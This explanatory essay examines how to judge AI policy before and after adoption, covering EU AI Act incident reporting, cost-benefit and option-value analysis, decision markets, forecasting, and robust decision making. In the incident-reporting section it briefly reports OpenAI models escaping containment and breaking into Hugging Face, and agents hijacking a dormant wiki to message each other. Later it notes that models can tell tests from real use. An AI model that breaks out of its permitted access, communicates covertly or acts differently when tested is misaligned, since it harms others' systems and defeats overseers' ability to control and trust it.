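A reported incident is a proxy outcome, something measurable that stands in for the harm we care about. The EU's AI Act will produce many incident reports. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) describes this duty as a way to help authorities correct problems in time and build public trust.

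If reporting improves, the number of reports can rise while the number of incidents falls. Suppose there are 100 serious incidents a year and companies report 20% of them. A new law then reduces incidents to 60 a year and leads companies to report 60% of those. Reports rise from 20 to 36, so the law appears to have made AI more dangerous even though it prevented 40 incidents a year.

A second, independent list of incidents can help correct this. Suppose researchers find 20 incidents through victims and news reports, and 12 of them are also among the 36 that companies reported. Companies therefore reported about 12/20 = 60% of incidents, and the total is about 36 / 0.6 = 60. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. If journalists learn of incidents mainly from company reports, the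 overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

Lists based on news coverage can count the same incident more than once. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, has at least three entries about one attack. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) was followed by others a week later and in August, when there was more news about it. Counting entries without checking for duplicates would therefore partly measure how much coverage incidents receive.

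Companies may also respond to the measure itself, since Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. If regulators or customers treat a low number of reports as a sign of safety, a developer can improve its record by preventing incidents, but also by monitoring less or deciding that an incident wasn't serious. Regulators can weaken this incentive by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has done so, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but companies may wait to see whether it keeps to that before they report freely.

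Even an honest company can't report what it doesn't notice, so a developer with poor monitoring may report fewer incidents than a careful one. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

Paperwork can also take time away from safety work. If a safety team has 1,000 hours a month for testing and must spend 200 of them writing reports, it will do a fifth less testing unless the company hires more people. Some of that time is well spent, because investigating one incident can prevent the next. A Commission spokesperson said that reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident report concerned OpenAI agents that took over a dormant website in the spring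 to send each other messages. The Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI filed it, so the public can't tell whether the company met its duty to report promptly.

Developers control most of the data. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that almost everything known about the attack came from OpenAI. But since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to evaluate the models itself. The Next Web reports that the unit responsible has 36 people, which limits how many reports it can check. The office also has a tool for whistleblowers, who can reveal incidents that a company has chosen not to report.

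Some measures are harder to manipulate than the total number of reports. Evaluators could record how long a company takes to notice an incident, how often an outsider notices it first, and whether the same failure happens again after the company promised to fix it. A company can't easily improve its record on outside detection by monitoring less, because outsiders would then find more of its incidents first.

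### When a proxy is good enough to act on

A treatment can improve a proxy while making the outcome worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a randomised trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

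To avoid this mistake, we need evidence that changing the proxy changes the outcome, not just that the two go together. This evidence can come from elsewhere, such as engineering. For example, if the computer holding a model's weights isn't connected to a network, nobody can steal them over that network. An inspector who confirms the disconnection has learned something useful about the risk of theft, even if nobody has ever tried to steal the weights. We have no comparable reason to think that a longer safety plan makes a model safer.

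The proxy should also be hard to improve without improving the outcome, and someone outside the regulated company should be able to check it. Surprise tests by an outside evaluator meet this standard better than tests the company chooses and runs itself. However, recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so even an independent test may not show how a model behaves when it isn't being tested.

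How good the proxy has to be depends on the decision. The Comptroller's test calls justified repairing New York's complaints hotline, because the repair is cheap and complaints can't help enforcement if they never arrive. But the calls didn't justify repealing Local Law 144, which might work if it were better enforced. A rise in published audits wouldn't justify copying the law across the country, because employers could publish more audits without hiring more fairly.

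The same applies to the EU's incident reports. If reports double in the first year, the AI Office shouldn't conclude that models have become twice as dangerous or that the AI Act has backfired. But if a developer reports that its agents have escaped through a flaw it had promised to fix, the office has good reason to demand a better fix without waiting to learn whether incidents are rising or falling overall.

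## Estimating a policy's effect before it is adopted

Audits, incident counts and natural experiments can measure a policy's effect only after it has been adopted somewhere. Lawmakers usually have to vote before then, so they rely on estimates of what the policy would do.

### Cost-benefit analysis

The standard method in government is cost-benefit analysis. Officials list what a rule would change, put a money value on each change, and subtract the costs from the benefits. They also discount later amounts, so at the UK government's usual rate of 3.5% a year, £100 in ten years' time counts as about £71 today.

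Gibson and Tang (2025) argue in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that this method doesn't suit AI rules well, because the rules' costs and benefits are very uncertain and some of the possible harm is close to existential. For example, if a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion, raising its estimated yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.2% adds £10 billion a year to the expected harm. That could outweigh everything else in the analysis, and nobody can say which probability is right. But the legal scholar Daniel Farber warns that ignoring such outcomes could seriously skew the result.

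Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the UK government, compared two policies against a baseline of no new AI rules. One was a central AI regulator with requirements similar to those in the EU's draft AI Act, and the other was a set of lighter rules that existing regulators would enforce. The study estimated the sales that AI companies would lose because of bans, compliance costs and nervous investors, and the sales they would gain if customers trusted AI more. It also estimated that the central regulator would cost £38 million to set up and need 500 staff at about £100,000 each per year.

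Frontier Economics estimated that the central regulator would cost AI companies £3 billion more in revenue over ten years than the lighter rules. Most of the loss came from banned products. But Frontier Economics could not put a value on the harm the bans would prevent, so it counted a ban on a dangerous product as a loss of everything people would have paid for it. For this reason, it warned readers not to rely on the numbers alone. It also left out the effects on research and trade, and assumed that every business would comply.

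The government's own analysis had the same gap. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compared these options over ten years:

| Option | Costs | Benefits with a money value | Net benefit | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory principles for existing regulators | £203 million | £36 million | −£168 million | Low |
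| A legal duty on existing regulators to consider the principles | £387 million | £36 million | −£351 million | Medium |
| A central regulator with compulsory rules | £7,567 million | £57 million | −£7,510 million | High |

Officials put a money value on only one benefit, extra demand for AI. They assumed that either of the first two options would raise public trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and worked out that this would earn AI companies about £3 million in 2023. They had no data on how much people trusted AI to begin with.

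Based on the monetary estimates alone, doing nothing was the best option. The government preferred the second option, perhaps sensibly, because of benefits it had scored only as low, medium or high.

Other governments have estimated even fewer effects. Frontier Economics notes that the study behind the EU AI Act's impact assessment calculated only compliance costs. In the US, the White House office that reviews regulations examines only the rules that agencies propose. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) points out that nobody therefore applies cost-benefit analysis to a decision not to act, which may be more dangerous than acting when the risk is catastrophic.

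### Break-even analysis

When officials can estimate a rule's costs but not its benefits, they can use break-even analysis to work out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. For example, the UK's preferred option would break even if its unpriced benefits were worth £351 million over ten years.

The assessment's case study on discrimination roughly estimates one of these benefits. It cites an estimate that workplace discrimination costs the UK £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that and the new rules prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be £127 million. The 1% and the tenth were assumptions, and officials could not establish what period the £127 billion covered. If it was a yearly cost, preventing discrimination alone would pay for the policy in about three years, but if it was a total, the benefit would cover only about a third of the shortfall.

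The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, finds break-even analysis most useful when officials can at least put an upper or lower bound on the benefits. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. To break even, it must reduce the yearly risk by:

$10 billion / $10 trillion = 0.1 percentage points

If every expert puts the existing risk at 1% a year or more, the rule needs to remove at most a tenth of that risk to cover its costs. If every expert puts it at 0.05% or less, the rule can't cover its costs even by removing all of it. Either conclusion holds even if the experts disagree on the exact number.

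This calculation assumes that the rule can't make things worse. If it might, we need the probability q that it works, the reduction g in yearly risk if it does, and the increase h if it backfires:

expected reduction = q·g − (1 − q)·h

Suppose the $10 billion rule has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.3 points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.2. The expected reduction is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.1 points, so the rule just breaks even. Someone who ignored the possible backfire would expect a reduction of 0.18 points and think the rule was worth almost twice its cost.

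The formula also gives the lowest probability of success at which the rule is worth adopting:

break-even q = (required reduction + h) / (g + h) = (0.1 + 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%

The high stakes in AI make almost any chance of helping worth the money only if the policy can't backfire. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the required reduction falls to 0.01 points, but the break-even probability falls only to 42%. The break-even probability never falls below h / (g + h), which is 40% here, because higher stakes also make a backfire worse.

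When the stakes are very high, making a policy safer is therefore more useful than making it cheaper. With a $100 trillion catastrophe, halving the rule's cost reduces the break-even probability from 42% to 41%, while halving the size of the possible backfire reduces it to 27.5%.

Some economists have calculated how much is worth spending to reduce the risk from AI. US officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. He estimates that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Shulman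 and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

These calculations estimate how much reducing the risk would be worth, but they don't show which policies would reduce it. In Jones's calculation, the result depends on how effective the spending is. If a policy is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it by the same amount, placing a higher value on human life strengthens the case against the policy.

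### The value of waiting

A policy can pass a cost-benefit test and still be worse than waiting. Suppose a rule costs $40 million a year. There is a 50% chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous, in which case the rule prevents harm worth $100 million a year. If the AI is safe, the rule prevents nothing. After one year everyone will know which it is. Over two years, the expected net benefits in millions of dollars are:

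| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule now and keep it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, then pass it only if the AI is dangerous | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Pass it now, then repeal it if the AI is safe | 10 | 30 | 40 |

In a year when nobody knows whether the AI is dangerous, the rule is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = $10 million, so a permanent rule is worth $20 million over two years. A government that waits gets nothing in the first year, but in the second it passes the rule only if it is needed, for an expected value of 0.5 × (100 − 40) = $30 million. Waiting is therefore worth $10 million more, because it avoids a 50% chance of paying for a useless rule in the second year. Economists call the value of keeping a decision open "option value".

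AEI's *The Value of Waiting* uses this reasoning to argue for delaying AI bills. Regulators can act now or wait for new information before using their authority, much as a company can postpone an investment. But the last row of the table shows that the argument depends on the rule being hard to repeal. If lawmakers would repeal the rule once it proved unnecessary, it is better to pass it at once. They may not, since restrictions can outlast the reasons for them, as the rules on recombinant DNA did.

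Waiting is also useful only if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose the truth comes out during the first year with probability k, and the government passes the rule anyway if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth 30k + 10(1 − k), which is more than 20 only if k is above 50%. For ordinary defects in AI products, a year of experience might well be enough. For rare catastrophes it probably won't be, because even ten years without one are weak evidence about whether a policy is needed.

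Waiting is sometimes the irreversible choice, because if a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights during the first year, nobody can recall the copies. A rule passed in the second year might then prevent only half the harm, which would make waiting worth 0.5 × (50 − 40) = $5 million. In this example, waiting beats a permanent rule only if the later rule can still prevent more than 80% of the harm.

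A government can also choose something between a full rule and no rule. *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate later. Suppose that without any rule there is only a 20% chance of learning the truth in the first year, so waiting is worth $14 million. A reporting requirement that costs $5 million and raises the chance to 80% would increase that value to $26 million, or $21 million after subtracting the cost, which is slightly better than passing the full rule now. Gibson and Tang similarly describe AI regulation as an investment that governments can delay, expand, revise or abandon, as long as they monitor its effects and are willing to reopen their decisions.

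### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. A stronger form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky, so a developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Gibson and Tang think policymakers can reasonably err on the side of caution with AI because the possible harm is so great.

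Option value can also favour early action, but this depends on what the action costs and what people would learn by waiting. If the chance that the AI is dangerous in the two-year example were only 10%, passing a permanent rule now would lose $60 million on average, while waiting would gain $6 million. The strong precautionary principle would still require the rule, because nobody has shown that the AI is safe.

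The two approaches agree more often as the harm grows. If the rule would prevent $1 billion of harm a year instead of $100 million, a 10% chance of danger would be enough to justify passing it now.

When nobody knows the probabilities, one way to apply the principle is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* accepts that this approach is tempting for problems such as AI, but finds serious difficulties if eliminating the worst case would be very costly, rule out enormous benefits, or create uncertain risks of its own.

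The last difficulty applies to any policy that might backfire. A national pause might prevent a catastrophe at home, but it might also cause one if development moves to a less careful country. Lawmakers could use the precautionary principle to argue for or against the pause, so they would still have to judge which danger is more likely, perhaps with a set of probabilities if they can't settle on a single number.

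### Models of how regulators learn

Economists have built more general versions of the two-year example to find out whether AI companies should release products quickly or slowly. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that people learn about AI's dangers over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Delay is attractive in their model because people who wait learn just as much without being exposed to the harm. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only by using AI, and that they are more likely to discover it when more of them use it.

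In Gans's model, full use of AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods. With probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Results in the second period count for a fraction δ of those in the first. If everyone uses AI in the first period, the damage becomes obvious, and people stop using it if they can. The expected value of doing this is:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The January 2024 version of the paper has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus follows from the expression above.) Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and δ is 0.9. Without learning, AI would be worth adopting only if the chance of harm were below 33%. With learning, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm, because people can abandon AI if it turns out badly.

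If adoption is irreversible, the same numbers make immediate full adoption best only when the chance of harm is below 21%. At a 30% chance, it is best to let about 59% of potential users have the technology in the first period. This has a good chance of revealing any harm while leaving fewer people stuck with the technology.

Gans was mainly thinking of lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His assumption suits harms like these better than it suits a catastrophe, because people can usually still withdraw a faulty chatbot once its faults appear. If a model took control of critical infrastructure, it might be too late to use what people learned from it. Researchers can also find some dangerous abilities by testing a model before release, as Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption implies. A policy that is right for one kind of harm may therefore be wrong for the other, even when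 both come from the same model.

A third group of economists changed its advice after changing an assumption. The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that government approval was not enough, because developers would still create systems that were too risky. Making developers pay for all the harm they caused would work only if they could afford it, and a company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can't pay for most of it. The paper therefore recommended compulsory testing on a small group of users, combined with liability.

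In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and that regulators can't see what developers believe. Liability now fails even if developers can pay for the harm. Suppose a product is worth $100 million and society expects it to cause $150 million of harm, while its developer expects only $50 million. The developer expects to profit after paying for the harm, so it releases the product. A tax based on expected harm could correct this only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. Developers would have a reason to pretend to be more pessimistic than they were.

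The new recommendation is a two-stage approval process. The regulator either allows a system's release or first requires a test with a limited number of users and uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of limiting access to learn about risks, though Anthropic did it voluntarily.

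Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024, revised January 2025) found that liability works better than advance restrictions in many cases. The choice between liability and approval therefore depends partly on whether developers and society agree about the danger, and in AI they often don't.

The 2026 model also measures success by the regulator's own beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, two-stage approval will block useful systems, and the outcome will still count as optimal in the model. The model also assumes that regulators can withdraw a product after the first stage, and that a small test is informative. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, considers general-purpose models a poor fit for such controlled trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, because the models have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the loss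 from wrongly approving or blocking one.

### Conditional forecasts and decision markets

Another approach is to ask forecasters for conditional forecasts of what will happen if a policy passes and what will happen if it doesn't. A decision market collects these forecasts by letting people bet. In one market, traders bet on whether a serious AI accident will happen if a bill passes, and they get their money back if the bill fails. In a second market, they bet on whether an accident will happen if the bill fails, and they get their money back if it passes. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system of government based on such markets, in which voters would choose the goals and markets would choose the policies.

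The trouble is that even perfectly accurate forecasts can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose AI could turn out to be alarming or calm, with equal probability, and that a safety policy cuts the risk of catastrophe by a quarter in both cases:

| | Chance that the policy passes | Risk with the policy | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming world | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| Calm world | 20% | 3% | 4% |

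Lawmakers are more likely to pass the policy when AI looks alarming. If it passes, there is therefore an 80% chance that the world is an alarming one. If it fails, there is an 80% chance that the world is calm. The correct forecasts are:

risk if the policy passes = 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 3% = 12.6%

risk if it fails = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%

The average risk would be 9% if lawmakers always passed the policy and 12% if they never did, so the policy lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. It seems to raise the risk by 5.4 points because the bill's passage is itself evidence that AI is dangerous, just as being in hospital is evidence of illness. The forecasts are therefore a poor guide to whether lawmakers should pass it.

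The error can also hide a backfire. If lawmakers mostly passed a harmful policy in calm times, the forecasts could make it look protective.

The cleanest remedy is to decide at random. Lawmakers could announce a 5% chance that they will decide on the bill by coin toss, with all bets refunded if they don't. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the state of the world, so traders would put the risk at 9% if the bill passed and 12% if it failed, correctly implying that the bill lowers the risk. The refunds are essential because if bets also counted when lawmakers decided in the usual way, a 10% chance of a coin toss would only change the forecasts to 12.2% if the bill passed and 7.7% if it failed.

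Few parliaments would decide a national AI law by tossing a coin, and traders might doubt that they would. A bet would also count only if lawmakers tossed the coin and it landed the right way. That leaves a 97.5% chance that the bet is cancelled, so traders would have little reason to research it carefully. Randomising is more realistic for small decisions that an agency makes often, such as which companies to inspect.

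Forecasters could instead give separate estimates for each situation. In the example, they would forecast the risk with and without the policy, first in an alarming world and then in a calm one. Both comparisons would correctly show a reduction of a quarter. But this works only if the questions cover everything that affects both the policy's chances of passing and the risk. If lawmakers have seen a secret intelligence report, for example, forecasters will still learn something about the risk from the policy's passage.

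Publishing the evidence and opening the market just before the vote would help for the same reason. Once traders know everything lawmakers know, they can infer much less about how dangerous AI is from the result of the vote.

Markets also have particular difficulty with catastrophes. Traders who correctly predict the end of civilisation can't collect their winnings, so they have little reason to bet on it. A market could use a less extreme outcome, such as the number of serious incidents, but it would have the same problems as any other proxy. The effect of a single policy may also be too small to detect. If a law lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, ordinary errors in the two prices could easily exceed that.

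### How well forecasters have done on AI

All these methods depend on someone's predictions, and forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting other events) estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put it at about 9% and the superforecasters at about 2%.

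In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems. A single surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but both groups of forecasters had erred in the same direction.

Averaging many forecasts wouldn't have corrected this error, because most of them were wrong in the same direction. The error also matters for option value. Suppose a rule takes two years to write and officials expect a dangerous ability to arrive in four. They seem to have two years to spare, but if progress is twice as fast as they think, they need to start writing the rule immediately.

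AI has almost caught up with the best human forecasters on shorter questions about many subjects, though professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems in spring 2025 in tournaments run by the website Metaculus. Governments may soon be able to get good forecasts cheaply on hundreds of questions, such as whether a bill will pass or how many companies will comply with it.

People or systems that predict events well can't necessarily predict what a policy will change. A forecaster who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing finds out whether it passed, and can learn from many such questions. But nobody can check a forecast that the bill will prevent ten accidents, because nobody observes how many would have happened without it. Suppose two forecasters both correctly predict 30 accidents under a new law, but one thinks there would have been 40 without it and the other thinks 25. They get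 the same score, although one believes that the law works and the other that it backfires.

Researchers could test the second skill by asking forecasters to predict the results of experiments and natural experiments before anyone knows them. For example, forecasters could predict how much the November 2026 rule on rented chips will delay the Chinese developers that relied on such chips, relative to those that didn't. If their predictions for this and other policies are more accurate than assuming no difference, there will be more reason to trust their estimates for policies that have no comparison group.

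## Choosing policies that hold up across many possible futures

Cost-benefit analysis and conditional forecasts need probabilities, and people often can't agree on them for AI. They can instead look for a policy that works acceptably in most of the futures they consider possible. Robust decision making is a method for finding such a policy.

This approach grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet took weeks to get there, and both sides' forces were public knowledge. Sceptics at RAND challenged the model builders to predict the war. The builders declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions, and the sceptics questioned how useful that insight was.

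Starting in the early 1990s, RAND analysts Lempert and Popper developed a way to choose policies when the future is hard to predict. At the time, one was working on climate change and the other on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Even when a model can't predict the future, analysts can use it to work out what would follow from a given set of assumptions. By running it thousands of times with different assumptions, a method called exploratory modelling, they can find which assumptions a policy depends on.

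### The steps

1. List the policies, the uncertain factors that could affect their results, the measures of success, and one or more causal models that connect them.
2. Simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. Find the conditions that separate the futures in which a policy succeeds from those in which it fails.
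4. Compare what people would gain and give up under each policy.
5. Revise the policies to deal with their failures, add new futures, and repeat.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) illustrates the method with an early RAND study of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The study's model had 30 uncertain factors. The researchers selected 1,611 futures that matched the previous 50 years of economic history but differed up to tenfold in emissions by mid-century. A tax combined with subsidies did better than a tax alone, except where climate damage was small or clean technology spread easily without help. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for futures that contradicted this conclusion and found none.

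### Comparing policies by regret

The following example is invented. A country is choosing between strict licensing of advanced AI models, a disclosure rule, staged rules and no policy. The staged rules start with disclosure and add compulsory tests and licences if certain warning signs appear. Analysts consider four futures:

- Visible danger: models become dangerous, and government tests detect this in time.
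- Flight abroad: models become dangerous, but strict rules drive developers to countries with weaker ones.
- Skipped checks: the models are manageable, but competition leads companies to neglect safety.
- Safe AI: models do little harm with or without rules.

Each policy gets a score for its net effect compared with no policy. Its regret in a future is how far it falls short of the best policy for that future:

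regret = best available score − policy's score

The table gives the scores, with regrets in brackets:

| Policy | Visible danger | Flight abroad | Skipped checks | Safe AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | 6 (0) | −4 (5) | 5 (0) | −3 (3) | 5 |
| Disclosure only | 1 (5) | 1 (0) | 2 (3) | 0 (0) | 5 |
| Staged rules | 4 (2) | −1 (2) | 4 (1) | −1 (1) | 2 |
| No policy | 0 (6) | 0 (1) | 0 (5) | 0 (0) | 6 |

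If developers move abroad, for example, disclosure scores highest, at 1, so strict licensing has a regret of 1 − (−4) = 5. The staged rules are not the best policy in any future, but they are never more than 2 points behind the best. A government would choose them if it followed the minimax regret rule, which selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Other reasonable rules can lead to different choices. A government that looks only at each policy's worst score would choose disclosure, which never does worse than no policy. Analysts can also count the futures in which a policy's regret stays within an acceptable limit. With a limit of 2, the staged rules pass in all four futures and every other policy passes in two, but with a limit of 1, all four policies pass in two. It is therefore best to agree on the rule before seeing the results.

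Changing a single score can also change the ranking. If officials noticed the warning signs too late, and the staged rules scored 0 instead of 4 in the visible-danger future, their largest regret would rise to 6, and strict licensing and disclosure would tie for first place. The case for the staged rules depends on officials acting in time, so that is the assumption to investigate first.

### Finding the conditions under which a policy fails

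With four futures, anyone can see from the table where strict licensing fails. With thousands, analysts need an algorithm to find the pattern, a step they call scenario discovery. A common version works like this:

1. Mark each future as a success or a failure.
2. Draw a "box" that contains all the futures.
3. Try cutting a thin slice, such as 5% of the futures, from either end of each factor's range. Make the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
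4. Repeat until the box is very small, then choose one of the boxes made along the way.

A good box contains most of the failures (high coverage), and most of the futures in it are failures (high density). It should also be simple enough to describe in a sentence.

The earlier game between an AI developer and a specialist company can show how this works. Suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.45 for the specialist alone. Nobody knows how much revenue a unit of safety earns, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, or whether the developer's share of the revenue is 20%, 60% or something in between. Everything else is as in the basic case. If we spread 10,000 futures evenly over these ranges, the floor makes the product safer in about 4,000, changes nothing in 3,700 and backfires in 2,300. These boxes describe the backfires increasingly narrowly:

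| Box | Share of all futures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Safety earns 0.9 to 1.3 | 40% | 100% | 58% |
| Safety earns 0.9 to 1.2 | 30% | 95% | 73% |
| Safety earns 0.9 to 1.1, and the developer's share is at least 40% | 10% | 43% | 100% |

The box from 0.9 to 1.2 is probably the most useful, because it has only one condition and misses few failures. It also matches the earlier result that a floor backfires when it is set slightly below the level of safety that products would have had without it. A regulator can check for this by testing the products before setting the floor.

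The next step is to revise the policy. If the regulator also sets a floor of 0.25 for the developer, the share of futures in which the policy backfires drops from 23% to about 0.5%. However, in the extreme case where safety earns only 0.5 and the developer's share is 20%, the developer's payoff falls by almost half compared with the single floor, and the product gets no safer. The specialist saves more than the developer loses, but the developer would still have reason to oppose the second floor.

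### Policies that change with the evidence

An adaptive pathway is a plan that sets out in advance when a government will switch from one policy to another. It has signposts, which are facts to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which officials act. The staged rules above could move from disclosure to compulsory tests when an outside evaluator finds that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Under a different trigger, the government could suspend licensing if a certain share of AI training moved abroad, while it sought an agreement with other countries. This would reduce the regret from training moving abroad while keeping the option value of strict rules.

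Triggers can also end a policy. In the carbon study, a subsidy stopped once the new technology had gained enough market share, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years. An AI testing rule could similarly lapse if the tests had found nothing useful by a certain date.

A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, the best score rises by 4 points a month, and a licensing rule takes 12 months to put in place. The latest safe trigger is:

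100 − 12 × 4 = 52

If progress then doubles to 8 points a month, models go from 52 to 100 in six months, and the danger arrives six months before the rule takes effect. So an adaptive policy still relies on a forecast, though a shorter-range one than a fixed policy needs. Writing the rule in advance can help more than forecasting. If lawmakers do this and the rule then takes only three months to put in place, a trigger at 52 works even if progress is four times as fast as expected.

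Setting the trigger lower also gives more time, but causes more false alarms. Researchers found this trade-off when they tested adaptive plans for the Colorado River in thousands of futures. Plans that triggered new water projects earlier failed in fewer futures, but their costs varied more and could be much higher.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the US, and the rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The seven states that share the river could not agree on new long-term rules. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge of the dams, used methods it had first developed with RAND for a 2012 study. According to its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), earlier plans left the reservoirs with too little protection because they relied on probabilities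 that did not convey the real risk.

The Bureau of Reclamation explains that scientists expect the river to become drier but disagree about how likely any particular flow is. The bureau therefore tested each option in 400 futures. Maven's Notebook (2025), a water news site, reports that the bureau combined four ways of projecting the river's flow because none was clearly the best.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes an option's robustness, its ability to meet a goal across many futures, from its vulnerability, the flows at which it is likely to fail. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet. Ten feet below that, the dam can no longer generate electricity and may not release water reliably. Water volumes in the table are in millions of acre-feet a year:

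| Option | Largest planned cut in deliveries | Futures in which Lake Powell always stays above 3,500 feet | Ten-year average flow at or below which it is likely to fall under that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 12.5 |
| Preferred plan | 3.6 | 58% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 9.3 |
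| Maximum Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 8.1 |

People who disagree about the climate can still use the last column. The driest ten years on record averaged 11.8, and the ten years to 2026 will probably average about 11.5. Basic Coordination and Supply Driven would therefore probably fail if recent conditions continued, while the preferred plan would fail only if the river became considerably drier.

The two measures sometimes rank the options differently. Supply Driven keeps Lake Powell high enough in more futures than Basic Coordination does, but it becomes likely to fail at a higher flow. This may be partly because the percentages cover 2027 to 2039, while the thresholds cover only the first ten years. No option did well in every future. In the driest group of futures, even the three most protective options left Lake Mead below its critical level of 975 feet in about half or more of all months.

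The government chose a plan that protects Lake Powell less well than two of the others, because it also wanted to limit cuts to water users and keep enough water flowing downstream. The plan sets a ten-year framework, and officials expect to issue new operating rules under it every two years. They must consider further action if they expect Lake Powell to fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet. The first rules came out on 21 August 2026, when both lakes had just reached record lows, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

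The simulations made the choices clearer but didn't determine who should give up water. The plan could still lead to a legal fight (Snider, 2026, *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*). It is too early to tell whether the reservoirs will do better than they would have under a plan based on forecasts.

### How far the method has reached AI policy

AI policy involves the kinds of disagreement that robust decision making is meant to handle, but so far researchers have mostly recommended the method or borrowed its ideas rather than applying it in full. RAND lists water, energy and coastal planning as areas where it uses the method. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that when experts are sure to be surprised, relying on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. The paper is about the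 rapid growth of human activity over the past 75 years, not AI specifically.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to use AI forecasts to build a range of scenarios, including ones with very fast progress, instead of planning around a single date. It also recommends asking how forecasts would change under different policies. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) proposes a method for finding where universities' AI policies break down.

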